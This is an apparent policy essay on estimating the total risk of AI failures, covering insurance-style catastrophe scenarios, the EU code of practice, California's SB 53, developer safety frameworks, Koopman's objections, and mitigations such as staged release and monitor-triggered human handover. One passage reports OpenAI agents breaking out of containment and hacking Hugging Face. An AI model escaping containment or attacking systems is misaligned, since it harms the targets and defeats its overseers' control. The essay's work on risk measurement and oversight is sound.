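Someone still has to estimate the size and probability of catastrophes that have no precedent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss is the sum of the costs of a random number of events, and each cost is also random. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups.

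They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise can uncover catastrophes no one had imagined, so that they can be included in the total.

A US programme already does part of this for terrorism, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying it for AI. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares very large losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury also publishes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the exact coordinates of the crash and how long the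 cloud service stays down. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

The insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, but nobody asks them how likely it is, and the total risk depends on both. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants would cause a loss of more than $240 billion. If its annual probability is 1 in 10,000, it adds $24 million a year to the expected loss, and if it is 1 in a million, it adds $240,000. These figures differ by a factor of 100 even if the damage estimate is perfect.

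This weakens the essay's reply to critics who worry that such exercises would spread alarm about AI. Carpenter and his co-authors answer that underwriting plays down the least plausible catastrophes, but it can do so only if underwriters judge plausibility, which *Dark Speculation* proposes and the terrorism exercise doesn't require.

They also consider whether AI disasters might be too large and too interconnected for the method. They reply that insurers already study similar damage from other causes, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001 but a thriving market for it exists now. The government backs that market for the largest losses, so it is weak evidence that insurers can price such losses unaided. According to EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on incidents. Anthropic warned in its filing for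 a stock market listing that its own insurance may not cover the scale of harm from AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

The proposal doesn't depend on insurers selling any cover, though, and its low cost is a good reason to try it. One scenario a year would be far too few for the assistant's 2,000 rare modes, but ten well-chosen scenarios could be very useful for severe losses, where a few events make up most of the total.

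### Do current rules ask for a total?

#### The EU code of practice

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers who sign it must analyse these risks one at a time, but Measure 4.1 also requires them to determine whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, with a safety margin.

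So the code does cover the total risk, but it sets no limit on it and gives no rule for adding the parts. Developers choose and justify their own criteria, which for most risks are tiers of model capability. Measure 3.4 lets them express an estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". Suppose a developer identifies 20 systemic risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster within a year, and judges each acceptable. If the disasters never coincide, the overall chance of one is 2%, which might not be acceptable. A developer who instead labelled all 20 risks "low" would have no numbers to add and could call the overall risk low too.

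#### California's frontier AI law

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

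The words "single incident" exclude the frequency tail. Suppose one in every 100 of the assistant's 18,000 annual incidents seriously injured somebody. The law's duties on catastrophic risk wouldn't apply to these 180 injuries a year, because only one or two people would be hurt at a time. Most of the injuries would also fall outside the listed kinds of conduct.

The law is less clear about a single fault that causes many small harms. If an AI agent stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the total would be $1.2 billion. That would count only if the thefts were a single incident rather than 600,000 separate ones, and the law's list of definitions doesn't include "incident".

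California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and to review their assessments when they decide whether to deploy a model. Developers set the thresholds themselves, and the law doesn't limit the sum of the risks they accept. A state Assembly analysis describes the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

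The high threshold also limits what the state learns. After OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the event didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Near misses like this could help estimate the rate of worse incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

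#### Developers' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every developer policy it studied relied on capability thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Each threshold is either reached or not, so the results for several dangers can't be added together to estimate total risk.

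Anthropic comes closer to an overall assessment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a section on Risk Reports. These appear every three to six months and assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first under version 3, the *Risk Report* of February 2026, assessed several categories of catastrophic risk and concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient" risks. That is a sensible way to study a severity tail, where a few risks may matter more than all the rest, but it doesn't produce a total for ordinary failures.

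Some rules in other fields do address total risk. Before accepting the risk of a military system, project staff who follow the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* must ask whether they have reduced the risk from the identified accidents as far as reasonably practicable, "individually and in total". Managers review the system's combined risk as well as each separate risk. Aviation goes further by starting from a numerical total and dividing it among failure conditions, and neither the EU code nor SB 53 has an equivalent.

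### Objections to a single figure

#### False precision

A figure such as 1,970 incidents a month looks far more exact than it is, and people may remember it and forget the range, so it is better to round it to 2,000 incidents and print the range beside it. Leaving the figure out would be much worse, because an assessor who drops 2,000 rare modes as negligible is in effect estimating their total as zero.

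A decision often needs less precision than people expect. If the operator will accept 100 incidents a month, the range of 840 to 2,470 for the tested modes is already too high. If the operator will accept 2,000, the range includes the limit, so the estimate is too imprecise to decide, but the developer can work out how much more testing would help. Four million conversations would produce about 60 failures and narrow the range to about 1,150 to 1,930, just below the limit. The total would still have to stay below 2,000 after adding the allowance, which more of the same testing can't reduce.

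The objection is much stronger for catastrophes. When a catastrophe's probability is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100, the developer shouldn't add it to a measured count, which is another reason to keep separate totals.

#### Choosing the categories

A developer can also influence the result by choosing how to define the categories, and limits on separate categories are especially easy to evade this way. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 per category and a risk is 3 in 1,000, the developer can split it into four categories of 0.75 in 1,000, and all four pass. A limit on the sum prevents this, because splitting a measured risk doesn't change its total.

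A developer could still make the risk look smaller by moving the boundary between "serious" and "minor" so that awkward cases count as minor, or by counting trivial interactions as conversations. Including 100 million automated greetings, for example, would halve the assistant's failure rate per conversation without reducing the number of incidents. The grading rules should therefore be set before the test, and the developer should report the number of incidents per month alongside the rate. Outsiders given a random sample of the graded failures can also regrade them by their own rules.

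#### Harm that a good total can hide

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman raises a different objection, which would hold even if the total were exactly right. He imagines that all American cars become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects that the public would still reject the cars, with good reason, despite the much lower total.

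In another of his examples, passengers in robotaxis face no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Since about 7,500 pedestrians died in 2022, total deaths would still fall by almost half. The benefit would go to people who could afford the rides, and more pedestrians would die.

Koopman concludes that a single measure is the wrong approach, because whoever sets the weights lets one group's safety outweigh another's. He instead proposes a set of constraints that a vehicle must all meet. Among other things, it should be no worse than human drivers overall, shift no substantial risk onto an identifiable group of road users, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and do nothing that could lead to a human driver losing their licence. Once a vehicle meets all the constraints, he sees no reason to delay deploying it until it is perfect.

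This is a strong case against using a total alone, but Koopman keeps the total as one of his constraints and explains why the others can't replace it. Safety recalls require someone to identify a specific defect, so a car that crashes more often than others with no identifiable pattern counts as safe enough under that system. An assistant whose incidents come mostly from 2,000 unrelated modes would pass in the same way, and only a total would reveal the problem.

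Constraints can cause deaths by holding back a system that would save lives overall. Koopman accepts that the first acceptable systems might save somewhat fewer lives than the maximum possible. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe system, a system that is safe for everyone has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The developer can limit false alarms by choosing the groups in advance and testing any surprising result on new data.

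For the assistant, this means breaking the total down by who was harmed and how. A new version that cuts incidents from 1,500 to 1,000 a month but doubles the number of wrong doses for children shouldn't pass just because its total fell.

### What to do about a high total

Suppose the operator will accept 100 ordinary incidents a month, and the estimate is about 2,000. Under the EU code, a developer who finds a systemic risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The operator has the same options for ordinary failures. The table compares four responses, using figures explained below it.

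| Response | Seen modes | Unseen modes | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 320 | 1,180 | 470 |
| Fix every mode seen in the test | 0 | 1,180 | 470 |
| Stop answering medical questions | 190 | 710 | Probably lower |
| Release to 5% of users | 16 | 59 | 24 |
| Hand 1% of conversations to people | 150 | 540 | Unknown |

#### Patching

Fixing the failure modes seen in the test would remove at most 320 incidents a month and would not reduce the other lines. Patching can achieve more once the assistant is in use, because a month of real conversations is 100 times as large as the test. All five common modes and nearly 800 of the rare ones would appear in that month. If the developer noticed and fixed all of these, about 610 of the 1,500 monthly incidents would remain.

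That would take nearly 800 repairs in a month. At 50 a month, clearing the 2,000 rare modes would take more than three years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that period. Patching is therefore best used on the common modes, where each successful repair prevents 100 incidents a month, compared with one every two months for a rare mode.

#### Limiting use

Blocking a risky kind of use also prevents failures from unseen modes within it, because the developer only has to know where failures happen. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of conversations but 6 of the 15 failures in the test. Refusing them would prevent about 40% of incidents while giving up 5% of use. With only 15 failures, the true share could be from 16% to 68%, so it would be worth grading more medical conversations before deciding.

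The incidents that a restriction prevents aren't all a net gain, because people who can't ask this assistant may ask a worse one or go without an answer they need. A narrower restriction, such as refusing only questions about children's doses, loses less of the assistant's benefit but protects against fewer of the failure modes that haven't been seen yet.

#### Staged release

If only 5% of its users had access, the assistant would cause about 100 incidents a month and so meet the operator's limit, although its failure rate would stay the same. The developer would gain time to learn from real use, including uses that the test left out, while fewer people are exposed. The EU code lists this kind of staged release among its examples of safeguards, with access "gradually expanding" as monitoring results come in.

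If we ignore the allowance, a month at 1% of users followed by a month at 10% would cause about 165 incidents, compared with 3,000 in two months of full release. Over those two stages, the developer would see 11 million conversations, 11 times as many as in the test. The stages can't show that severe failures are absent, because a severe mode that occurs once in 200 million conversations has only a 5% chance of appearing in those two months. A small release also gives little protection against a catastrophe that needs just one malicious user, unless the developer checks who the users are.

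#### Safeguards that don't depend on the failure mode

The assistant could also hand a conversation to a person whenever it, or a separate monitor, is unsure of the answer, which doesn't require knowing the failure mode in advance. Suppose 1% of conversations are handed over, these contain 60% of the failures, and people correct 90% of those failures. This would prevent 54% of incidents, counting both seen and unseen failure modes.

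Handing 1% of the assistant's conversations to people is expensive. That is a million conversations a month, which would occupy about 520 full-time staff at five minutes each. The benefit also depends on how well the monitor chooses, since handing over a random 1% would catch only 1% of the failures. A system that is confidently wrong won't trigger a handover, as Koopman warned about robotaxis.

The developer can check this before release by running the monitor on the failures from the random test. The singletons are the most informative, because they stand in for the modes that nobody has seen. If the monitor flags 7 of the 12 singletons, it should flag roughly the same share of unseen failures, provided nobody tuned it on those conversations. With only 12 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The test can't show how the monitor would do on failures that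 graders miss, so that entry in the table is left unknown.

Combining responses achieves more than any one of them. If the developer fixes the seen modes and hands over uncertain cases, about 540 incidents a month remain from unseen modes. Even if the allowance of 470 doesn't fall, the total is about 1,010. The operator could then release the assistant to 10% of its users instead of 5% and stay at about 100 incidents a month.
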